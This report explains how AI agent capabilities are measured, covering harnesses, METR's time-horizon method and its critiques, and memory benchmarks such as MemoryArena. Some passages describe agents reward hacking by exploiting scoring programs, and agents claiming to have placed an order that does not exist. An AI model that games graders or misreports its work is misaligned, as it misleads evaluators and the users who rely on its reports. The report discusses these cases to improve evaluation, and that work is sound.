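# Measuring what AI agents can do: task duration, memory, embodiment, autonomy and learning in groups

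## What an agent evaluation measures

An AI agent is an AI model that, together with the software around it, takes many steps towards a goal using tools or a body. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent booking a flight searches for fares, fills in forms, reads the error message when a payment fails and tries again. In an agent evaluation, evaluators set tasks, let the agent work and check what it has achieved. An agent can be strong in one respect and weak in another, so evaluators measure several dimensions of capability separately. Five of them matter for any long job in the real world: how long a task an agent can complete, what it remembers, whether it can act through a body, how far it can work without people, and whether groups of agents learn from one another.

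Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of criteria and tests, compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical boundary. It defines an agent as a system that runs in a loop, perceiving its surroundings, tracking the state of the task, deciding, acting and adjusting to what happens. By this definition, a script that orders forty cartons of milk every Monday is not an agent, but a system that detects unsold milk and reduces the order is.

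### The model and its harness

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The model cannot open a file or send an order on its own. To do such things, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, stores its notes and selects its input at each step.

At the start of each step in the loop, the harness assembles the instructions, the recent history and a description of the available tools, and passes them to the model. The model replies with a proposal, such as a call to a supplier's ordering system. The harness checks the proposal, carries it out if the rules allow it, and adds the result to what the model reads next. According to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the harness also controls how errors are returned to the model and when the agent retries or stops. The supplier's system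 and the stock records are outside the harness, in the environment. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the harness from both the environment and the criteria for success.

"Harness" can also mean an *evaluation* harness, the infrastructure that runs a test from start to finish and adds up the scores. Here it always means the agent's own harness.

### From a task to a score

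A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with rules for scoring them, so that evaluators can compare different agents on the same work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a test with set inputs and criteria for success, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. The grader may be a program, another model or a person. Where possible, it should check the state of the environment after the trial, because an agent may say it has ordered milk when there is no order in the supplier's database.

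The success rate is the share of trials in which the agent succeeds. It is an estimate, because model outputs vary from run to run and the tasks are only a sample of the work the evaluator is interested in. An agent that succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks would probably score somewhat differently on another 100 of the same kind. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. For 60 successes in 100 independent tasks, the interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. With 600 successes in 1,000 such tasks, it narrows to about 57% to 63%.

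A confidence interval covers only the sources of error included in its calculation. Zhang and colleagues computed theirs by redrawing the tasks at random 2,000 times and recalculating the scores each time. This accounts for chance variation in the selection of tasks within their chosen benchmarks, but not for how closely those benchmarks resemble real jobs.

### Why a score belongs to a model and a harness together

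Anthropic treats an evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the harness and model working together, because the harness also affects the score. For example, suppose two agents use the same model, but one harness returns a supplier's full error message and the other returns only the word "failed". Their scores will differ because the first agent can correct its order, while the second has to guess what was wrong.

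Researchers measure the harness's effect with crossed comparisons, in which they change the harness while keeping the model and tasks fixed, then change the model while keeping the harness and tasks fixed. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business operations, tested ten models under five harnesses. With the same model and tools, the gap between the best and worst harness ranged from 3.5 to 15.4 percentage points. Which harness gives the higher score also depends on the model. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, Kimi K3 scored higher under Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher under OpenAI's Codex. No simple correction can therefore subtract the harness's effect and leave a score for the model alone.

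The harness can also have very little effect. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents organise scattered information, the average effect of each harness stayed within one point, about the size of the variation between repeated runs, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across benchmarks, the choice of model shifted scores over a range about five times as wide as the choice of harness. Some reported harness effects may partly reflect how the harness was connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. The model usually matters more, but the harness can change the ranking of models with similar scores. A score is therefore incomplete without the name of the harness, and a claim that one harness beats another by a few points needs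 repeated runs with the same agent, tasks and settings.

### Five dimensions in one shop

The owner of a small shop might ask an agent to keep the shelves stocked for a month. The agent can read the sales records, write to suppliers, place orders and spend from a fixed budget. It succeeds if the shop rarely runs out of what customers want, throws little away and stays within the budget.

*Duration* is the length of the job an agent can complete. Placing one order for a shop is a short task. Restocking the shop for a month is a long task made up of many orders that affect each other. For example, ordering too many crisps in the first week uses up money and shelf space needed in the third. Evaluators often express duration as a time horizon, which is the time a human needs for tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

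*Memory* concerns what the agent retains and can use later. For example, if a dairy writes on the 3rd of the month that it will close on the 20th, the agent must recall the message around the 18th so that it can order early. Memory also includes lessons from experience, such as that a bakery's deliveries are always two trays short.

*Embodiment* means perceiving and acting through a physical or simulated body. In a shop, this includes carrying in orders, unpacking them, filling the shelves, moving older yoghurts to the front and spotting a crushed packet that is still listed as saleable in the stock records. An agent without a body can handle the purchasing, but a person or a robot must do these physical tasks.

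*Autonomy* is how much of the task the agent carries out without human direction, correction or approval. If the owner rewrites every second order, the agent has done only part of the work, even if the shelves look perfect at the end of the month.

The last dimension, *population-level learning*, means that a group improves through what its members pass on to one another or to successors. Suppose a chain has twenty shops, each with its own agent. One agent discovers that a wholesaler runs short before public holidays and records this where the others look, and the other nineteen agents order earlier for the next holiday.

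### Four pairs that are easy to confuse

**Human time** is how long a skilled person needs for a task, and **run time** is how long the agent works on it. If a shopkeeper needs three hours to compare suppliers' price lists and an agent does it in four minutes, the human time is three hours and the run time is four minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a time horizon measures tasks in human time, not how long an agent can act autonomously. METR takes the geometric mean of people's successful completion times, which very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. It thinks these times are probably longer than an expert would need on the job, because its testers know less about the surrounding work than a professional would.

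Calendar time is different from human working time. An hour of ordering a day for thirty days takes thirty hours of human time but spans a month, with long waits for deliveries. "A month of work" can therefore mean a month of skilled labour or a small job that stays open for a month, and the two test different things. The shop's agent also has to deal with suppliers who answer late or change their minds. METR (2026) notes that most human tasks that last months require collaboration, whereas all the tasks in its own suite are self-contained.

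**Context window and persistent memory.** A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at one time. Apart from what the model learned in training, everything it uses to choose its next action has to fit in this window. Persistent memory is information an agent can still use after its current context or session has ended, usually because the harness has saved it in a file or database. A larger window lets the agent read more of this week's sales at once, but does not by itself carry the dairy's message from one session to the next. Saving the message in a file has no effect on the order if the agent never opens the file again. Guo and colleagues recommend designing the context window and persistent memory together, because summaries determine what the model can see now and stored records determine what it can recover later.

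The amount of unsupervised work in an agent's log reflects both what the agent can do and what its owner allows. An owner may insist on approving every order above £200, in which case the log would show an agent that constantly stopped for approval, even though it might have managed without. Another owner might give the company card to an agent that cannot do basic arithmetic. Lassiter and Bent report an argument by Feng and colleagues that designers can set autonomy independently of capability, so a test of capability cannot replace a measure of autonomy. Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who does the long-term planning to an observer who can watch but not intervene. Separating ability from permission in a log takes further evidence, such as what happened when the owner relaxed the approval rule.

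A group of agents can work faster than a single agent without learning as a group. Twenty agents can check twenty suppliers' catalogues faster than one, but if none of them passes on anything that improves later work, the group will be just as fast next month but no better at the task. A rising success rate may not mean the group is learning, because more agents make more attempts, and more attempts produce more lucky successes. To show learning, an evaluator has to compare groups that can share what they find with groups that cannot, giving both the same number of attempts.

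### Where the dimensions overlap

These dimensions overlap. A month of restocking tests memory as well as duration, because no model can be relied on to fit thirty days of sales, emails and deliveries in its prompt. Guo and colleagues argue that long tasks in general, from software projects to exploration by embodied agents, require plans, summaries and checkpoints stored outside the prompt. An evaluator therefore cannot use the score alone to distinguish an agent that plans well but forgets from one that cannot do long jobs. The evaluator could test this by giving the agent a complete handover note every morning. If it then gets through the month, memory was the obstacle.

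Lassiter and Bent divide capability differently, into five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, by which they mean logical consistency across memory, context and intent. Only autonomy has the same name in this report. Environmental interaction covers both moving through a building and calling a software tool, so it would include both the shop's robot and its ordering system. Duration is not a separate dimension; goal-directed behaviour includes both the number of steps in a plan and the time from the start of a task to its end. Learning and adaptation concerns the individual agent, and no separate dimension covers what a group learns.

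That scheme works well for sorting the many criteria by which people call something an agent. Keeping duration, memory and embodiment separate is more useful for judging whether an agent could take over a job, because an employer can make up for a weakness in each differently, with shorter assignments, better records or a person to do the physical work. Both divisions are choices made for a purpose, not findings about how agents work internally. The choice of dimensions also affects any composite score, which combines several dimensions into one number.

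No single test covers the shop's month. Researchers draw on several kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it would look like in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Timed tasks | How long a job, in human time, can an agent complete? | Jobs that take a shopkeeper ten minutes, an hour or a day |
| Memory tests and long runs | What does an agent retain, and does it use it? | A supplier's message on the 3rd that matters on the 18th |
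| Simulated and physical trials | What can an agent do with a body? | Unpacking a delivery, first in simulation and then in the stockroom |
| Records of real use | How far do agents work without people in practice? | Logs of orders, approvals and corrections by the owner |
| Experiments with groups | Do agents improve through what others pass on? | Twenty shops with shared notes against twenty without |
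| Repeated and altered tests | Does success survive repetition and small changes? | The same week again, with one supplier's order form redesigned |
| Statistical comparisons across models | Do the abilities rise together? | Many different agents, each with a score on every part of the job |

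## Timed tasks: how long a job an agent can complete

The best-known measure of duration is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to compare. An agent may score 90% on one benchmark and 5% on another, and an employer can't tell from either score what work the agent could take over. Benchmarks also saturate. Once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores no longer distinguish them. A time horizon compares models released years apart on one scale, which is how long tasks take humans.

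### Choosing the tasks

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sources. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take people between one minute and about 30 hours. Seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each of which takes an expert about a working day. METR wrote the remaining 66, single steps that take one to 30 seconds, so that it could also measure early models that could not complete longer tasks.

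Picking out the shell script from a list of four files takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip. Kwa and colleagues think tasks start to resemble self-contained pieces of paid work at around an hour.

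A task counts as long only if its parts depend on one another. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. By the same reasoning, thirty unrelated orders for a shop are thirty short tasks rather than one month-long restocking task.

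A program scores every task, and where partial credit is possible, METR sets a threshold that counts as success. Some tasks come in families, such as building crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that can complete one task in a family can probably complete another, so METR gives tasks in large families less weight. HCAST's designers also did not use current models' failures to select tasks. Many benchmark designers do, which makes models look weaker compared with people than they are.

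### Timing people

METR hires professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. METR averages the times of the successful attempts only. If a task has no reliable successful attempt, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check of the task.

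People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, or about 51%. An agent that completes half of the tasks at some length is therefore not being compared with people who complete all of them. METR's average also leaves out failed attempts, which is a statistical problem because a person who gives up after six hours still gives some evidence of how long the task takes.

### Running the agents

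METR first tries a new model on a small development set, where it chooses a harness and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set, limiting the time and the amount of text the model may process. Models and keyword searches then flag runs that look like reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

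### From success rates to a horizon

Each agent now has a record of successes and failures on tasks of very different lengths. Success generally becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the decline. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability is one half. Because the logarithms are to base 2, each doubling of the task's length lowers that expression by β, so going from one minute to two lowers it as much as going from four hours to eight. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that best match the agent's record.

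For an agent with h = 4 hours and β = 0.6, the curve gives a 77% chance of completing a task that takes one hour, 65% for two hours, 50% for four, 35% for eight and 23% for sixteen.

To find its 80% horizon, look for the x at which σ(x) = 0.8. This is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon lies 2.31 halvings below four hours. Two to the power of 2.31 is about 5, and 240 minutes divided by that leaves about 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found the same ratio in their data, with 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. (An agent with a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time would follow a different curve, with an 80% horizon about a third as long.)

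A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first suite. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who gives such an agent the same kind of job each week may therefore find that it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

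### From horizons to a trend

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, using a logarithmic vertical axis on which every doubling covers the same distance. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. If one model has a horizon of one hour and another released nine months later has a horizon of eight hours, the horizon has doubled three times, so the doubling time is three months.

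Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months across 13 models from 2019 to early 2025. An exponential trend fitted the points much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models at the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

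METR calculates its confidence intervals by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts. Two models that attempt the same tasks share much of the error that comes from how those tasks were selected, so the comparison between them can be more certain than their wide, overlapping intervals suggest.

### A larger suite in January 2026

By the end of 2025 the hardest tasks in the first suite had become too easy. In January 2026 METR replaced the suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or they were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops.

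METR re-estimated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the first suite. Half of those 14 appear below, with 50% horizons in minutes and 95% intervals in brackets. All these values predate a correction METR made in March 2026.

| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
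| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The older models moved down and the newer ones up, which makes the line steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, although METR had to keep the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to calculate that figure.

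Over a year, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6, one of 131 days by about 7 and one of 89 days by about 17. The 131-day and 89-day estimates come from the same suite and differ only in the year their data starts. METR explains the change between suites by saying that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It chose them without a rigid rule, but it considers the new suite better overall.

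The new testing software made less difference. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 minutes under Vivaria to 270 under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under Vivaria, which METR takes as fairly good evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the testing software. On the new tasks, o3's horizons under the two were nearly the same, at 116 and 119 minutes.

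### The top of the scale

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation's regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that holds estimates back from extreme values. METR calculated horizons differently before and after that date, so comparing an earlier value with a later one can't show progress.

After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally. Her colleague David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

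The upper end of the interval is so high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Estimating the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50% requires many tasks that it usually completes and many that it usually fails. When there are almost none that it usually fails, a curve that crosses 50% at 12 hours and one that crosses at 50 hours fit the results almost equally well. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models, but that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

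Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges the need for them, since most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. But timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. METR had already cut back on human timing in Time Horizon 1.1, where only five of the 31 long tasks have a measured human time and the other 26 rely on estimates. The first suite had fewer than half as many long tasks, but six had measured times.

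The chart also omits some models because METR does not have the capacity to test every release. In the summer of 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon.

### The update of November 2026

METR published its next major revision on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concentrate on abilities that could speed up AI research itself, and the second half of their title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to improve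 exponentially. (The summary also credits the original plot with a doubling every four months. The 2025 paper's figure was seven.)

The update's judgment tasks have no equivalent in the earlier suites. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both resemble a research organisation's daily work. Deciding which experiment is worth running or whether an argument is sound takes judgment, and no program can check the answer.

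METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation-design tasks, where models of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both findings can hold if the bar is lower than what METR's employees would find useful, but the summary does not include METR's definition of the bar.

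The gap between judgment and coding is probably due in part to how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to success, works best when a computer can check each attempt. A computer can check code by running tests, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction is any good. Automatic checking also makes coding tasks easy to put in a benchmark, so automatically scored tasks tend to come from the fields where training has helped most. METR's Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

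### How much the human times matter

METR treats the time a human takes on each task as an exact number, although it may be an average of two or three attempts or somebody's guess. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the people who gave up are evidence that the tasks take longer than the successful attempts suggest.

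Systematic error matters more. If METR's times were all too long or too short by as much as one person's working speed typically differs from another's, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 12 hours could then correspond to a true horizon of anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This follows from the formula, because if every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the whole line on the chart shifts up without becoming steeper. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. For example, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, whose times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for everyone else. The true horizons would then have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this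 and asked METR for the data. The post is an unreviewed analysis by one person, who used AI to write practically all the code, but the code is public, so others can check it.

### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks with 26 AI systems. He estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems solved it, a technique psychologists use to design exams. He then fitted a curve relating difficulty to human time, which allowed the effect of each doubling to vary.

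The relation was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, a task that takes a person ten times as long is only slightly harder for an agent. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's horizons also predicted results on held-out data better than METR's did.

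In Time Horizon 1.1, as METR published it in January, the two versions of GPT-4 had horizons of about three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour. Most of the growth between them falls in the flat stretch, where a modest gain in ability produces a large gain in minutes. If Fithian is right, the later rise from one hour to several took more improvement per doubling, so if the doubling time stayed the same after early 2025, the underlying ability would have been improving faster than before. The finding also makes it risky to assume that the straight part of the relation continues into tasks of days or weeks, where the suite has little data. Fithian recommends reading horizons together with plots of how well human time predicts difficulty, particularly as METR and others add longer tasks.

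### Cheating and the score

When an agent cheats, it is hard to decide how to score the run. The evaluator can count it as a failure because the agent did not do what the task asked. Counting it as a success is defensible if the agent could have solved the task honestly. The evaluator can also discard the run.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at four-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 50, cheats in 20 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 50% if the cheated runs count as failures, 62.5% if the evaluator discards them and 70% if they count as successes. With β = 0.6, and assuming a similar pattern at other task lengths, the same runs therefore give a horizon of 4 hours, about 7 hours or nearly 11 hours, depending on how the evaluator counts the cheated ones.

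METR has reviewers rescore cheated runs case by case, and it has rewritten or removed tasks that encouraged cheating. Neither step shows whether the agent would have found an honest solution if the shortcut had been closed. When a model cheats often, a report of its time horizon should state how the evaluator treated those runs, just as it should name the harness.

### Are the tasks too artificial?

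In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls many of METR's tasks extremely unrealistic. He points out that Kwa and colleagues themselves list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones, starting with automatic scoring. Lee makes a similar point about benchmarks in general, noting that tasks at work are usually connected to others and involve other people, that the goal may change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

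METR accepts much of this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. But it defends the trend. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 factors that make work messy, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. At a given length, models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and clean ones. Kwa and colleagues also repeated the method on SWE-bench Verified, a separate collection of real software repairs, and again found exponential growth, with an even shorter doubling time.

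This is reasonable evidence that the trend extends beyond the cleanest tasks. It is weaker evidence about real jobs, because a program could score even the messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues say their checks could have detected only large differences, and they do not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job. METR later found that agents perform substantially worse when they are scored on the quality of the whole result instead of by automatic tests.

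OpenAI's internal figures suggest how large the gap in level could be. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Applying METR's curve to the two October figures, with each group of tasks placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released eight months earlier, was 12 hours.

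The comparison is rough because the agents differ and OpenAI estimated both the length of the tasks and the agents' success. Still, the difference is consistent with OpenAI's observation, reported by Newsroom America, that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A single horizon for "research" would hide that range. Similarly, a horizon for software is a poor guide to the level in other fields, where METR has found similar trends but very different values.

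### Are the human testers the right comparison?

A horizon of two hours refers to tasks that would take the people METR timed two hours. These people are skilled but new to the project they are working on, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Most of the long tasks have no measured human time.

METR replies that the testers are a suitable yardstick as long as readers know who they are. It suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on a small set of problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. When the researchers used the contractors' times, the agents' results were consistent with the horizons from the main suite.

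If that ratio held elsewhere, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take the resident expert between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes. A company deciding whether to give an agent work that its own staff now do should use the shorter times, while the longer ones suit a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer. The choice of comparison group changes the length of the horizon far more than most of the statistical corrections do, but it doesn't affect the doubling time as long as the ratio is the same for short and long tasks.

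### Is 50% too low a bar?

Few employers would keep a worker who failed at half their tasks. Witkin notes that horizons are much shorter when agents must succeed 80% of the time, though they grow at a similar rate. METR publishes horizons for both 50% and 80% success and argues that, because the two trends are so alike, horizons at even higher success rates probably follow a similar trend.

It gives a practical reason for not measuring horizons at higher success rates. In the worked example with a four-hour horizon, the 99% horizon would be about 70 seconds. To measure it, METR would need many very short tasks, and reliable human times for such tasks are hard to get. An agent with a 99% success rate fails once in a hundred attempts, so a single faulty task could account for most of its apparent failures.

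A new model can raise the 50% horizon without raising the 80% horizon. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, on the old suite, its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was the highest METR had recorded. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. Its 50% horizon was thus nearly 11 times its 80% horizon, compared with about 5 times in Kwa and colleagues' results. In the formula, this ratio gives a β of about 0.4, which means the model's success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer, so it completed some very long tasks but failed a fair number of short ones.

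Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon is more useful depends on how much harm a failure does. A programmer who can run the tests, see that the agent has failed and start it again loses little, so the 50% horizon is informative. If a shop's agent orders the wrong quantity of milk, it has already spent the money by the time anyone notices. The shop's owner would do better to look at the 80% horizon and still have someone check the larger orders.

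## Memory tests and long runs: what an agent retains and learns

A time horizon measures how long a task an agent can complete, but doesn't explain why it fails at longer ones. One possible reason is that the agent loses track of what it has seen or learned. Some tests for this check whether a model can find a fact in a long text, others whether an agent can recall facts from earlier sessions and keep them up to date, and others whether it can use earlier experience to do later tasks better.

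Suppose the shop's dairy emails on Tuesday the 3rd to say that it delivers on Tuesdays, then emails on the 12th to say that it will deliver on Thursdays from now on. In a long-context test, the evaluator pastes the whole month's emails into the prompt and asks which day the dairy delivers. In a test across sessions, the agent reads each email on the day it arrives, and the evaluator asks the same question two weeks later. An answer of "Tuesday" would show that the agent had kept the old fact and missed the change.

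To test whether the agent uses what it knows, the evaluator asks it to have enough milk in the shop for a school fair on Wednesday the 25th, without mentioning deliveries. The last delivery before the fair is on Thursday the 19th, so the agent has to order in time for that. An agent working from the old message would expect a delivery on the 24th and leave the fair without milk.

Passing the long-context test does not show that a model has the other abilities, because the evaluator has kept every email, given them all to the model and told it which fact to look for. Across sessions, the agent must save the messages, find them again and recognise that the later one replaces the earlier. To order the milk, it must also notice without a hint that the delivery day matters.

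### From recall to use

In early long-context tests, a model had to find a fact hidden in a long document. In 2024, two benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, extended this to questions about conversations spread over many sessions. LongMemEval tests five abilities: extracting a fact, combining facts from several sessions, reasoning about when things happened, updating a fact that has changed, and declining to answer when the conversations do not contain the answer. Commercial assistants and long-context models performed poorly on it.

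Scores have risen since. *Beyond Recall* (2026) gives published scores of 68% to 85% for memory systems on LongMemEval, depending on the system, model and test version. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents score close to the maximum on LoCoMo.

Neither benchmark requires the agent to do anything with what it recalls. Every correct answer in LongMemEval is a fact stated in the conversation. *Beyond Recall* tests whether a memory system captures how a particular person reasons, and a system at the top of LongMemEval can score near the bottom of that test.

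### How a multi-session test works

MemoryArena measures memory through actions. Each of its 701 tasks is a series of subtasks, 6.9 on average, and each subtask is a separate session. After a session ends, the agent can't directly access the session's record, so only the memory system can carry information forward. The memory starts empty. The harness retrieves whatever seems relevant at each step, and the memory system stores what happened at the end of each session.

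In the shopping tasks, the agent buys six products that have to fit together. If it bought a 75-inch television earlier, it needs a stand of about 70 inches, not 50. Each session offers suitable and unsuitable products and a rule, such as choosing the highest-rated one, so exactly one purchase is right. People checked every chain of products.

The travel tasks begin with one person's finished itinerary, and other travellers then join one at a time. One wants to have dinner with Rebecca, an earlier traveller, on the second day, and another wants a hotel rated at least two levels above hers. The agent can't satisfy either request without knowing what it booked for Rebecca.

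For the search tasks, He and colleagues took 830 difficult web questions and removed those an agent could answer in one interaction. They split the rest into searches that add one condition at a time, and kept 221. For the last group, specialists took 40 derivations in mathematics and 20 in physics from research papers and divided them into steps. All these tasks test whether an agent can build on earlier facts more than whether it can replace outdated ones, so they complement LongMemEval's questions about updates.

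He and colleagues calculate a success rate and a progress score. In shopping and travel, a task succeeds only if the final bundle or plan satisfies everyone. The progress score is the share of subtasks the agent gets right. Travel tasks also get a soft score, which gives credit for each condition met. If an agent meets seven of ten conditions for one traveller and five of ten for the next, its soft score is 60%, but its progress score is zero because neither plan is fully right.

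The results are far below those on the recall benchmarks. With GPT-5-mini as the model and its full history in the prompt, the agent met 52% of the travel conditions but completed no trips. It got 58% of the individual purchases right but solved only 1% of the shopping tasks. Success fell as the chain of subtasks got longer, whichever memory system the agent used.

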